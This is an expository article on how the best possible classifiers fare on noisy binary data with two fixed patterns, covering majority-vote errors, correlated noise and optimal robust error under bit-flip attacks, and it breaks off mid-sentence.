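# Adversarial vulnerability of optimal classifiers on noisy binary data in high dimensions

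## Optimal classifiers, random flips and adversarial flips: the basic ideas

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2014 for photographs that neural networks mislabelled after changes too small for people to notice. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) points to similar earlier work on spam filters. Most research since 2014 concerns trained networks and attacks on them. A smaller group of theorists instead works out what the best possible classifier would do, on data simple enough for an exact answer.

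A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender transmits it three times over a noisy line, which flips each copy independently with probability 0.1. The receiver guesses the label by majority vote over the three bits. The guess is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$, compared with an error probability of 0.1 for a single copy.

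Now suppose an opponent between the line and the receiver knows the label and the voting rule and may flip one bit. If all three copies arrived intact (probability 0.729), one flip still leaves a correct majority. If the line has already corrupted one copy, the opponent can flip another and make the vote wrong, so the error rate rises to 27.1%. Flipping one of the three bits at random would raise it only to 17.2%, because a random flip sometimes corrects an error made by the line. With two flips the opponent can overturn every vote, and the receiver does best to ignore the bits and always give the same answer, which is right half the time.

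With three bits, the gap between the random flip and the chosen one is modest. It grows with the number of bits.

### The best classifier, with and without an opponent

Suppose the receiver knows the probability of every combination of input and label. The Bayes-optimal classifier answers with the more probable label for each input. Its error, called the Bayes error, is the lowest that any rule can reach. If the string 110 arrives, label 1 would have produced it with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ and label 0 with probability 0.009, so the classifier answers 1 and is wrong one time in ten for this string. For three bits the Bayes-optimal classifier is the majority vote, and the Bayes error is 2.8%. A better algorithm or more training data cannot lower this error, because both labels sometimes produce the same string.

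The attack budget, $r$, is the largest change an opponent may make to the input, counted in flipped coordinates unless another measure is named. The robust error is the probability that some change within the budget makes the classifier give a label other than the original input's true label. It is never below the ordinary error, since the opponent can leave the input alone. The optimal robust classifier has the lowest possible robust error for a known distribution and budget. When the budget is zero, its error is the Bayes error, as *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) notes.

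The Bayes-optimal classifier and the optimal robust classifier can be quite different. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, give a minimal example with two inputs, one for each label, close enough together that the opponent can turn either into the other. The Bayes-optimal classifier tells them apart and never errs without an attack, but it always errs under attack. The optimal robust classifier gives the same answer for both inputs. In the three-bit example, majority vote is optimal in both senses when the opponent can flip one bit. When the opponent can flip two, a constant answer is the optimal robust classifier. Two flips is therefore the critical budget, the point at which even the optimal robust classifier does no better than guessing.

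Shaeiri and colleagues also prove that finding the optimal robust classifier is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The Bayes-optimal classifier, by contrast, follows directly from the probabilities. The difficulty of finding the optimal robust classifier is a large part of why exact results about attacks come from simple, symmetric distributions.

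### How big is a change?

A picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A picture of the more common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. We scale each value to lie between 0 and 1. There are three common ways to measure how far an altered picture is from the original.

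The Hamming distance, or l0 distance, between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ. Changing ten of an input's 3,072 values from 0 to 1 gives an l0 distance of 10, and so would changing the same ten values only slightly. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, here $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 1, the maximum possible when values lie between 0 and 1.

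By contrast, a change that moves every one of the 3,072 values by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, has an l0 distance of 3,072, the largest possible, but an l2 distance of only about 1.7 and an l-infinity distance of about 0.031. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 is the most common choice for CIFAR-10, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A budget in one measure is therefore a poor guide to a budget in another. A classifier might withstand bright specks on ten pixels but not a faint haze over the whole image, or the reverse. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that neither l2 nor l-infinity is a perfect model of human perception, though both have the merit of being explicit.

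The same change to every pixel gives a larger l2 distance in a larger picture. Moving every value by 8/255, for example, gives an l2 distance of 1.7 in the small picture and about 12 in the large one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore divide the squared l2 distance by the number of coordinates $n$. The result is the mean squared error per coordinate, which is about 0.001 for both pictures.

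The Hamming distance, which counts flipped bits, is a natural way to measure changes to binary inputs. Each flip changes a coordinate by exactly 1, so the l-infinity distance is 1 whether one bit flips or all of them do, and the l2 distance is the square root of the number of flips. Gourdeau and colleagues call the Hamming distance the only meaningful one on such inputs.

### What counts as a successful attack

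Suppose an opponent changes an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$, and let $c(x)$ be the true label of $x$. To decide whether the attack has worked, researchers have compared the classifier's label $h(x')$ with different labels. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) categorizes the resulting definitions.

- Error region: the classifier is wrong about the new point by the new point's own true label, $h(x') \neq c(x')$.
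- Prediction change: the classifier's answer has changed, $h(x') \neq h(x)$, whether or not either answer is right.
- Corrupted instance: the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the original point, $h(x') \neq c(x)$.

These definitions are equivalent if the classifier was right about $x$ and the change was too small to alter the true label. Both conditions are reasonable for a photograph that looks the same to everybody before and after the change, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice for accurate classifiers and small changes.

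The three definitions give very different results when small changes can alter the true label. Gourdeau and colleagues use parity as an example, where the true label of a string of bits is whether it has an odd number of ones. Suppose a classifier computes this perfectly. Flipping any one bit changes the true label, and the classifier's answer correctly changes with it. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but under the other two, every input has one a single flip away.

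An imperfect classifier can also look robust under one definition and fragile under another. Diochnos and colleagues worked this out for rules of the form "answer 1 if all of these bits are on", with every bit string equally likely. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when two particular bits are on, but a learned rule requires those two and eighteen more. By their formula for prediction change, an opponent needs ten flips on average to alter the rule's answer. Under the error-region definition, about one flip is enough. The opponent turns on whichever of the two relevant bits is off, so the true label becomes 1 while the rule still answers 0. Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition on grounds like these, and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer it too.

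The robust error defined above nevertheless uses the corrupted-instance definition, mainly because some inputs have no true label. In the three-bit example, both labels can produce 110, so the error-region definition has nothing to compare a prediction with. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the label the sender sent, and Gourdeau and colleagues point out that it carries over to data with no fixed labelling function. It is also more practical for testing image networks, because testers have labels for the original pictures but usually not for the altered ones. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts it for this reason. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) calls it "constant-in-the-ball" and describes it as the more widely used of the two definitions.

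This choice has a drawback. If the budget is large enough, the opponent can turn 000 into 111, and a receiver who answers 1 still counts as fooled, though anyone would have given that answer. A high robust error therefore counts against a classifier only when the budget is too small to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) similarly argues that the corrupted-instance definition suits problems where a wide margin separates the classes, and that the choice of definition should depend on the problem.

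### Why chosen changes do more than random ones

A binomial count is the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials, each with the same probability of success. The number of intact copies among the three bits is an example. With $N$ trials and success probability $p$, the average count is $Np$ and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Ten thousand tosses give 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the standard deviation falls from 10% of the average to 1%.

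The square root matters just as much for attacks. If we flip a hundred random bits in a long string with equally many ones and zeros, about half of the flips raise the count of ones and half lower it, and the net shift is typically about 10. An opponent who flips a hundred zeros shifts the count by 100. With ten thousand flips in a string much longer than 10,000 bits, the random shift is typically about 100 and the opponent's is 10,000. Because random flips mostly cancel and the opponent's flips all shift the count in the same direction, $r$ chosen flips shift it about $\sqrt{r}$ times as much as $r$ random ones.

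Something similar holds for classifiers on real-valued inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest l2 change that alters a classifier's answer with the amount of noise needed in a random direction. Where the boundary between the classes is flat, or nearly so, the random noise must be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ (55 for a CIFAR-10 picture), because most of a random step in a high-dimensional space runs parallel to the boundary. They also considered an opponent who can choose any change within a randomly picked subspace with 1% of the dimensions. The required change is then only about ten times the minimum, so even a severely restricted opponent needs a much smaller change than random noise does.

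Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used standard training to fit a ResNet-18, a common image network of moderate size, to CIFAR-10. It classified 94.85% of test pictures correctly. When they added uniform random noise of radius 0.03 to those pictures, its answers remained correct 97.64% of the time. Under AutoAttack, a set of strong attack algorithms, its accuracy was 0.0%. With random noise of radius 0.12, the 97.64% figure fell to 47.07%. Salvatore and colleagues report similar results for a larger network, with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% when an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, which is close to the 0.03 radius of the random noise in *PRBench*.

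Image networks are accurate, and small random noise hardly affects them. But an adversarially chosen change of about the same size makes them fail on almost every image.

If an optimal classifier would withstand the attack, the fault lies with the networks or how people train them, and better training might remove it. If the Bayes-optimal classifier also fails, another rule may still withstand the attack with lower ordinary accuracy, or no such rule may exist. Nobody can check this directly for photographs, because nobody knows their full distribution. Theorists can check it for data whose distribution they specify. The simplest such data extend the three-bit example to many bits, with one fixed pattern for each class and random flips applied to it.

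## Two noisy binary patterns: how error falls as informative coordinates are added

Shaeiri and colleagues set up the many-bit version with two fixed patterns, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(-1)}$, each a string of $n$ entries that are +1 or −1. A fair coin picks the label, 1 or −1. Each coordinate of the sample $x$ then independently matches the pattern for that label with probability $\tfrac12+t$ and takes the opposite value otherwise. The reliability margin $t$ lies between 0 and ½. At $t=0$ the sample is pure noise, and at $t=\tfrac12$ it is an exact copy of the pattern. The two patterns differ in $k$ of the $n$ coordinates, the informative ones. The three-bit example is the case $n=k=3$ and $t=0.4$, with the patterns 000 and 111.

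Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already used the special case in which the patterns are exact opposites, so every coordinate is informative, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They were inspired by MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which many pixels are almost fully black or white. Letting the patterns share some coordinates makes the model a little more like an image, since the corner of a digit image is black whatever the digit.

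The classifier here knows both patterns and the value of $t$. Learning them from samples is a separate and harder problem.

### The best rule is a majority vote

Let $d_1$ be the Hamming distance from $x$ to $\theta^{(1)}$, and $d_{-1}$ the distance to $\theta^{(-1)}$. If the label is 1, the sample $x$ arises with probability $(\tfrac12+t)^{n-d_1}(\tfrac12-t)^{d_1}$, because $n-d_1$ coordinates kept their value and $d_1$ flipped. The same expression with $d_{-1}$ holds for the label −1. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

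$$\frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid -1)}=\left(\frac{1/2+t}{1/2-t}\right)^{d_{-1}-d_1}$$

The fraction in brackets is greater than 1, so label 1 is more likely exactly when $x$ is nearer to $\theta^{(1)}$. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore picks the nearer pattern. Engineers use the same rule to decode messages sent over a noisy line.

In a coordinate where the patterns agree, $x$ either matches both or differs from both, so these $n-k$ coordinates don't affect which pattern is nearer. In each of the $k$ informative coordinates, $x$ matches exactly one pattern, and the nearer pattern is the one it matches more often. A sample with a million coordinates, of which 25 are informative, is therefore exactly as hard to classify as a sample of 25 bits.

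The likelihood ratio also gives the classifier's confidence in a particular answer. If the winning pattern leads by $m$ votes, it is the right one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1/2-t}{1/2+t}\right)^m}.$$

For a given lead, the total number of votes does not affect the probability that the majority is right. With $t=0.1$, a majority of 501 to 500 is right 60% of the time, the same as a single bit, while a majority with a lead of ten is right 98% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) works out a similar case with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

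### The exact error

The majority vote is wrong when more than half of the informative bits have flipped. For odd $k$ the Bayes error is

$$E_k=\sum_{i=0}^{(k-1)/2}\binom{k}{i}\left(\tfrac12+t\right)^i\left(\tfrac12-t\right)^{k-i}.$$

Here $i$ is the number of bits that agree with the true pattern, and $\binom{k}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ they are. For even $k$ a tie is possible. Both labels are then equally likely, and any answer is wrong half the time:

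$$E_k=\sum_{i=0}^{k/2-1}\binom{k}{i}\left(\tfrac12+t\right)^i\left(\tfrac12-t\right)^{k-i}+\frac12\binom{k}{k/2}\left(\tfrac14-t^2\right)^{k/2}$$

How the classifier breaks ties does not affect its error. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, note that several rules may be optimal but all have the same error.

An even $k$ gives the same error as $k-1$. With $t=0.1$, the error is 40% for one or two bits and 35.2% for three or four. The extra bit can reduce a lead of one to a tie but can't reverse it, so changing the classifier's answer because of that bit never lowers the error.

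Two extra bits do help. Starting from an odd $k$, they can only change the outcome if the existing vote was one short of a tie in either direction, and both new bits go against it. Two reliable bits are more likely to rescue a wrong majority than to spoil a right one. The net effect is to lower the error by

$$2t\binom{k}{(k-1)/2}\left(\tfrac14-t^2\right)^{(k+1)/2},$$

which is positive whenever $t$ is. For $k=1$ and $t=0.1$ this is 4.8 percentage points, the drop from 40% to 35.2%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the corresponding result for juries in 1785: if jurors are independent and each is right more often than not, a larger jury is more often right.

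### How fast the error falls

The binomial sum is exact but not very informative to look at. The number of correct votes has average $k(\tfrac12+t)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{k(\tfrac14-t^2)}$, and the majority fails when the number drops $kt$ below its average. For large $k$ the number of correct votes follows a bell curve closely, so that

$$E_k\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{t\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1/4-t^2}}\right),$$

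where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

An upper bound that holds for every $k$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A count of $k$ independent yes-or-no outcomes falls $s$ or more below its average with probability at most $\exp(-2s^2/k)$. Putting $s=kt$ gives

$$E_k\le\exp(-2kt^2).$$

A slightly different argument gives a bound that is always less than half of Hoeffding's. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities of $x$ under the two labels. The probability that $x$ occurs and the best classifier gets it wrong is half the smaller of the two, which is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$. Because the coordinates are independent, the sum of $\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$ over all $x$ is a product of one factor per coordinate, equal to 1 for an uninformative coordinate and $\sqrt{1-4t^2}$ for an informative one. This gives $E_k\le\tfrac12(1-4t^2)^{k/2}$,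 a special case of the upper bound of Kontorovich and Avital.

With $t=0.1$, so that each informative bit is right 60% of the time:

| Informative coordinates $k$ | Exact Bayes error | Normal approximation | $\tfrac12(1-4t^2)^{k/2}$ | $\exp(-2kt^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 41.9% | 49.0% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 45.1% | 90.5% |
| 25 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 30.0% | 60.7% |
| 101 | 2.09% | 2.01% | 6.4% | 13.3% |
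| 1001 | $8.1\times10^{-11}$ | $5.3\times10^{-11}$ | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ | $2.0\times10^{-9}$ |

The normal approximation is very accurate in the middle of the table but underestimates the error by about a third at the bottom. Each bit is more likely to be right than wrong, so the count of correct bits is slightly skewed, with a longer tail on the low side. At $k=1001$ the error depends entirely on that tail.

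The bounds are loose by a factor of 3 to 25 for the larger values of $k$, but the tighter one shrinks at the right rate as $k$ grows. Kontorovich and Avital also prove a lower bound, which here equals the upper bound multiplied by $\exp(-\tfrac12 w\sqrt{k})$, where $w$ is the logarithm of $(\tfrac12+t)/(\tfrac12-t)$. At $k=101$ the error is therefore between 0.8% and 6.4%. The exponent in this extra factor grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, while the exponent in the upper bound grows with $k$, so for large $k$ each additional coordinate multiplies the error by about $\sqrt{1-4t^2}$. For $t=0.1$ that is 0.98, so the error halves about every 34 coordinates.

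In all of these formulas, the error depends on $k$ and $t$ almost entirely through $kt^2$. If the bits are ten times closer to coin flips, reaching the same error takes a hundred times as many. An error of 1% takes about 130 coordinates at $t=0.1$ and about 13,500 at $t=0.01$. A high-dimensional input can therefore be easy to classify even if no single coordinate reveals much. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture were independent bits, each right only 51% of the time, the Bayes error would be about 4 in $10^{15}$.

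With $t=0.1$ and 1001 bits, the correct pattern leads the vote by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 31. Random noise must shift the lead by about six and a half standard deviations to overturn it. An opponent who chooses which bits to flip can reduce the lead by two votes with each flip.

### Bits of unequal reliability

Real coordinates are not equally informative. Suppose informative coordinate $i$ has its own margin $t_i$. The likelihood ratio is now a product of different factors, $(\tfrac12+t_i)/(\tfrac12-t_i)$ for each bit that matches $\theta^{(1)}$ and the inverse for each bit that matches $\theta^{(-1)}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best rule is a weighted vote, in which bit $i$ has weight

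$$w_i=\log\frac{1/2+t_i}{1/2-t_i}.$$

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). With natural logarithms, a bit that is right 51% of the time has weight 0.04, and the weight rises to 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. A 90% bit therefore outweighs a lead of five among 60% bits, but not six. A 99% bit outweighs a lead of 114 among 51% bits.

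The weights matter a good deal. With one bit that is right 90% of the time and twenty-five that are each right 60% of the time, the strong bit alone has an error of 10%, and a majority vote among the weak bits has an error of 15.4%. An unweighted vote among all 26 has an error of 12.5%, so adding the weak bits with equal weight is worse than ignoring them. The weighted vote has an error of 6.9%, because the weak bits outvote the strong bit only 1.3% of the time when it is right but 42% of the time when it is wrong.

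The tighter bound above extends directly, with one factor $\sqrt{1-4t_i^2}$ per bit. The factor is 0.6 for the 90% bit and 0.98 for a 60% bit. Since $0.98^{25} \approx 0.6$, the 90% bit lowers the bound about as much as twenty-five 60% bits. A lead of six among the 60% bits is enough to overrule the 90% bit, but the typical lead among twenty-five of them is only five.

Berend and Kontorovich point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives a poor bound here. If one bit is made far more reliable than the others, the bound stays away from zero even as the true error vanishes. They instead use the committee potential, $\sum_i t_i w_i$, and prove that the error is small if and only if this sum is large. For weak bits, $w_i$ is close to $4t_i$, so the potential is about $4\sum_i t_i^2$, and the sum of the squared margins takes the place of $kt^2$.

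A large number of informative coordinates therefore does not guarantee a small error. Suppose the margins shrink as $t_i=0.1/i$, so that the first bit is right 60% of the time, the second 55%, and the tenth 51%. Every coordinate is informative, but the squared margins have a finite sum. By Berend and Kontorovich's lower bound, the error stays above 17% however many coordinates the classifier reads.

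The optimal rule is still a weighted vote after two further changes to the model. First, one label may be more common than the other. If label 1 has probability $\theta$, the rule gains a constant term $\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, so a label that occurs 90% of the time starts with the same weight as a vote from a bit that is right 90% of the time. Second, a bit may give stronger evidence in one state than in the other, a case that Kontorovich and Avital treat in general. Suppose a pixel is white in 20% of the pictures of one class and in 1% of the pictures of the other. A white pixel then adds $\log(0.2/0.01)\approx3.0$ in favour of the first class, while a black one adds only $\log(0.99/0.8)\approx0.2$ in favour of the second.

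### What happens when coordinates share noise

The derivation used independence to write the probability of a sample as a product over coordinates. In practice, this is often the assumption that fails. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, and one shadow can change thousands of them at once.

The simplest failure is duplication. If 25 informative bits with $t=0.1$ come in five blocks of five identical copies, a majority vote among them is equivalent to a vote among five bits, and the error is 31.7% instead of the 15.4% for independent bits. Enlarging a picture by repeating each pixel also multiplies $k$ without adding information.

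Partial dependence is more common. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two informative bits, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always flip together. The variance of the number of correct votes is then $1+(k-1)\rho$ times what it would be under independence. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use this to define an effective number of votes,

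$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

meaning the number of independent votes whose average would vary equally much. In the example with five blocks, the average correlation over all pairs is 1/6, and the formula gives exactly 5. As $k$ grows, $k_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ and stops there.

Small correlations are enough to do great damage. Putting $k_{\text{eff}}$ into the normal approximation for $k=1001$ and $t=0.1$ gives these errors for the majority vote:

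| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective votes | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1001 | $5\times10^{-11}$ |
| 0.001 | 500 | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| 0.01 | 91 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |

Correlations can be large in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models grading the same items is worth about two independent votes.

The effective number is only a rough guide, though, because pairwise correlation does not determine the joint distribution of the votes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits this point to Kaniovski (2010). Two examples illustrate it. In both, each bit is right 60% of the time and $\rho$ is about 0.094.

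In the first example, a hidden condition such as the lighting makes all the bits 65% reliable in 90% of samples and 15% reliable in the other 10%. In the second, the bits are 45% reliable in half the samples and 75% reliable in the other half. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the error of a majority vote over many bits approaches the probability that the hidden condition pushes reliability below one half. This probability is 10% in the first example and 50% in the second. The effective-vote formula predicts an error of about 25% for both.

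The Bayes error differs from the majority vote's error here, because the majority vote is no longer the optimal rule. In the second example, with many thousands of bits, the share that matches $\theta^{(1)}$ is close to 45% or 75% when the label is 1, and close to 55% or 25% when it is −1. A classifier that uses these values can tell the four cases apart, and its error falls to zero as bits are added. The same method works in the first example, so in both cases dependence harms the majority vote but leaves enough information in the bits to determine the label.

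If the hidden condition varies continuously, the damage can be permanent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyse a model in which a bit's noise is the sum of two normal variables, one common to all bits and one its own. A bit flips if the sum crosses a threshold. If $\rho_z$ is the correlation between the sums for two bits, the error of a majority vote approaches

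$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1/2+t)}{\sqrt{\rho_z}}\right)$$

as $k$ grows, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With $t=0.1$ and $\rho_z=0.15$, which again makes the correlation between the bits themselves about 0.094, the limit is 26%. When both labels are equally common and have the same correlation, majority voting is optimal in this model, so 26% is also the limit of the Bayes error. Li and Hai prove more generally that a positive floor remains for every rule that uses only the votes.

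Dependence between bits can also reduce the error. Suppose three bits are each right 60% of the time, with exactly one wrong in 80% of samples and exactly two wrong in the other 20%. Errors then coincide less often than they would if the bits were independent, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time instead of 35.2%.

Even the coordinates that dropped out at the start can become useful. Suppose one informative bit flips 40% of the time, and one uninformative bit is +1 in both patterns and flips exactly when the informative bit does. The uninformative bit has the same distribution under both labels, so it is useless by itself. But when it is −1, the informative bit has flipped too, so the classifier can reverse it, and the Bayes error falls from 40% to zero.

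## The same two patterns under attack: how many flips the best classifier withstands

Suppose again that the bits are independent. An opponent who knows the label, both patterns and the classifier now flips up to $r$ bits after the noise.

Against a majority vote, the opponent's best plan is simple. Flipping an uninformative coordinate changes nothing. Flipping an informative bit that agrees with the true pattern cuts that pattern's lead by two votes, so a sample that the true pattern wins by ten votes survives four flips and is tied after five. For odd $k$, the attack succeeds exactly when at most $(k-1)/2+r$ informative bits agree with the true pattern. The robust error of the majority vote is therefore

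$$R_k(r)=\sum_{i=0}^{(k-1)/2+r}\binom{k}{i}\left(\tfrac12+t\right)^i\left(\tfrac12-t\right)^{k-i},$$

which is the binomial sum for the Bayes error with $r$ more terms. With three bits, $t=0.4$ and one flip, it gives the 27.1% found earlier by listing cases.

This is the error of one particular rule, and another might do better. Shaeiri and colleagues prove that the optimal robust classifier, under an assumption discussed below, is a threshold rule. It answers 1 if the sample differs from $\theta^{(1)}$ in at most $s$ informative coordinates, and −1 otherwise. With threshold $s$, the robust error is

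$$\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{s+r}\binom{k}{i}\left(\tfrac12+t\right)^i\left(\tfrac12-t\right)^{k-i}+\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{k-s+r-1}\binom{k}{i}\left(\tfrac12+t\right)^i\left(\tfrac12-t\right)^{k-i}.$$

The left-hand sum is the probability that $r$ flips can bring a sample with label −1 within distance $s$ of $\theta^{(1)}$. The right-hand sum is the probability that $r$ flips can push a sample with label 1 beyond that distance. The best $s$ minimizes the total. The formula needs a small correction at $s=k$, where the classifier always outputs 1. No flip can push a sample beyond distance $k$, so the error is exactly one half.

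Shaeiri and colleagues leave the choice of $s$ to numerical evaluation, but it can be determined by comparing successive terms. The minimum is always at either the middle threshold (the majority vote) or a constant answer. The Bayes-optimal classifier is therefore also the optimal robust classifier for every budget up to the one where guessing does as well.

The paper plots the case $k=50$ and $t=0.3$, where each bit is correct 80% of the time. Applying the formula to this case gives a robust error of 4.6% for ten flips and 48.6% for fifteen. With sixteen flips, no classifier has a lower robust error than one that always gives the same answer.

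Shaeiri and colleagues assume that the optimal robust classifier gives the same label to any two inputs that are equally far from $\theta^{(1)}$ in the informative coordinates. They justify this by the symmetry of the problem but do not prove it, and it isn't obviously true. A rule could consider which bits agree with a pattern as well as how many, and this might keep the two classes farther apart than a vote count does.

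### Pairing the samples of the two classes

If a sample $x$ with label 1 and a sample $x'$ with label −1 differ in at most $2r$ coordinates, an opponent who can flip $r$ coordinates can turn both into the same string $z$ by flipping half of the differing coordinates in $x$ and the other half in $x'$. Any classifier gives $z$ a single label, so it must be wrong on one of the two samples. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such a pair adversarially indistinguishable.

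The same reasoning extends from one pair to whole classes. A coupling is a way of drawing $x$ and $x'$ together so that each, on its own, has the distribution of its class. If 40% of the pairs in some coupling are within $2r$ of each other, every classifier has a robust error of at least 20%, because an attacker can make it misclassify at least one member of each such pair. Different couplings give different lower bounds.

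The best of these bounds is exact. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, write the optimal robust error for two equally common classes as

$$\tfrac12\left(1-D_r\right),$$

where $D_r$ is the smallest share of pairs more than $2r$ apart that any coupling can achieve. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the same result in a form that covers bit strings, and note that for finite sets of inputs it is essentially a classical theorem of König and Egerváry about matchings in graphs.

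Neither paper applies the theorem to the two-pattern model, but a suitable coupling is easy to build. The uninformative coordinates have the same distribution in both classes, so $x'$ can copy them from $x$. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the numbers of informative coordinates that vote for label 1 in $x$ and $x'$. The coupling puts the $k$ informative coordinates in a random order, shared by both samples. The first $A$ vote for label 1 in $x$, the first $A'$ do so in $x'$, and the rest vote for −1. In the original model, all arrangements with a given number of votes for label 1 are also equally likely, so both samples have the right distribution. They differ only in the coordinates between positions $A$ and $A'$, so their Hamming distance is exactly $|A-A'|$.

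The arrangement of the bits therefore doesn't help a classifier. Any pairing of the counts can be turned into a pairing of the samples at the same distance, so no classifier can beat the best one that uses only the counts, and Shaeiri and colleagues lose no generality by assuming symmetry.

In the three-bit example, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.001, 0.027, 0.243 and 0.729 under label 1, and the same probabilities in reverse order under label −1. With one flip, the opponent can push two samples together when their counts differ by at most 2, so the only bad pair is a count of 3 under label 1 with a count of 0 under label −1. Each of these counts has probability 0.729 under its label. Pairing as much of each as possible with other counts takes care of 0.271 and leaves 0.458 in bad pairs. By the theorem, the optimal robust error is $\tfrac12(1-0.458)=0.271$, the same as the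 majority vote's.

With many bits, the two counts follow bell curves of equal width, centred at $k/2 + kt$ and $k/2 - kt$. The opponent can shift each curve $r$ votes towards the other. The overlap of the shifted curves is the share of samples that the opponent can make indistinguishable, and the optimal robust error is half that share.

### The critical budget

The bell curves give a simple approximation to the optimal robust error for budgets up to $kt$:

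$$R_k(r)\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{kt-r}{\sqrt{k\left(1/4-t^2\right)}}\right).$$

At $r=0$ this is the earlier approximation to the Bayes error. Each flip takes one vote off the average margin of $kt$ votes above half, while the noise in the denominator stays the same. At $r=kt$ the error reaches one half, so the critical budget is about $kt$, rounded up to a whole number of flips. In the three-bit example, $kt$ is 1.2 and the critical budget is 2.

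Pydi and Jog also proved that no classifier beats guessing against an attack of budget $r$ exactly when some coupling of the two distributions places every sample within $2r$ of its partner. Here the average counts are $2kt$ apart and the distributions have nearly the same shape. Pairing samples by rank, from lowest count to highest, leaves every pair about $2kt$ apart, so the critical budget is again about $kt$.

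The following values for $k=1001$ and $t=0.1$ are calculations from the two formulas for $R_k(r)$ and do not appear in any of the papers:

| Flips $r$ | Optimal robust error | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8\times10^{-11}$ | $5\times10^{-11}$ |
| 25 | $8\times10^{-7}$ | $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| 50 | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 75 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 90 | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 101 | 50% | 50% |

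The error is negligible for the first half of the budget, and most of the rise comes in the last quarter. The number of flips a sample withstands is half its lead. This number averages 100 here, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so hardly any samples are misclassified after 50 flips and about half are after 100.

The Bayes-optimal classifier may not be the most robust one when some bits are more reliable than others. Take the earlier example of one bit that is right 90% of the time and twenty-five that are right 60% of the time. The Bayes-optimal weighted vote has an error of 6.9%. If an opponent can flip one bit, its robust error is 59%, worse than guessing, because reversing the strong bit cancels a lead of almost eleven weak votes. An unweighted vote among all 26 bits has a higher ordinary error, 12.5%, but a robust error of only 22.4% against one flip. (These robust errors are again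 direct calculations.) The choice between the two classifiers therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

### What more coordinates do to the budget

For any $k$, the critical budget is a share $t$ of the informative coordinates. The effect of high dimension therefore depends on how $t$ changes as coordinates are added.

If $t$ stays fixed, high dimension is good for the classifier. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the attacked vote, gives

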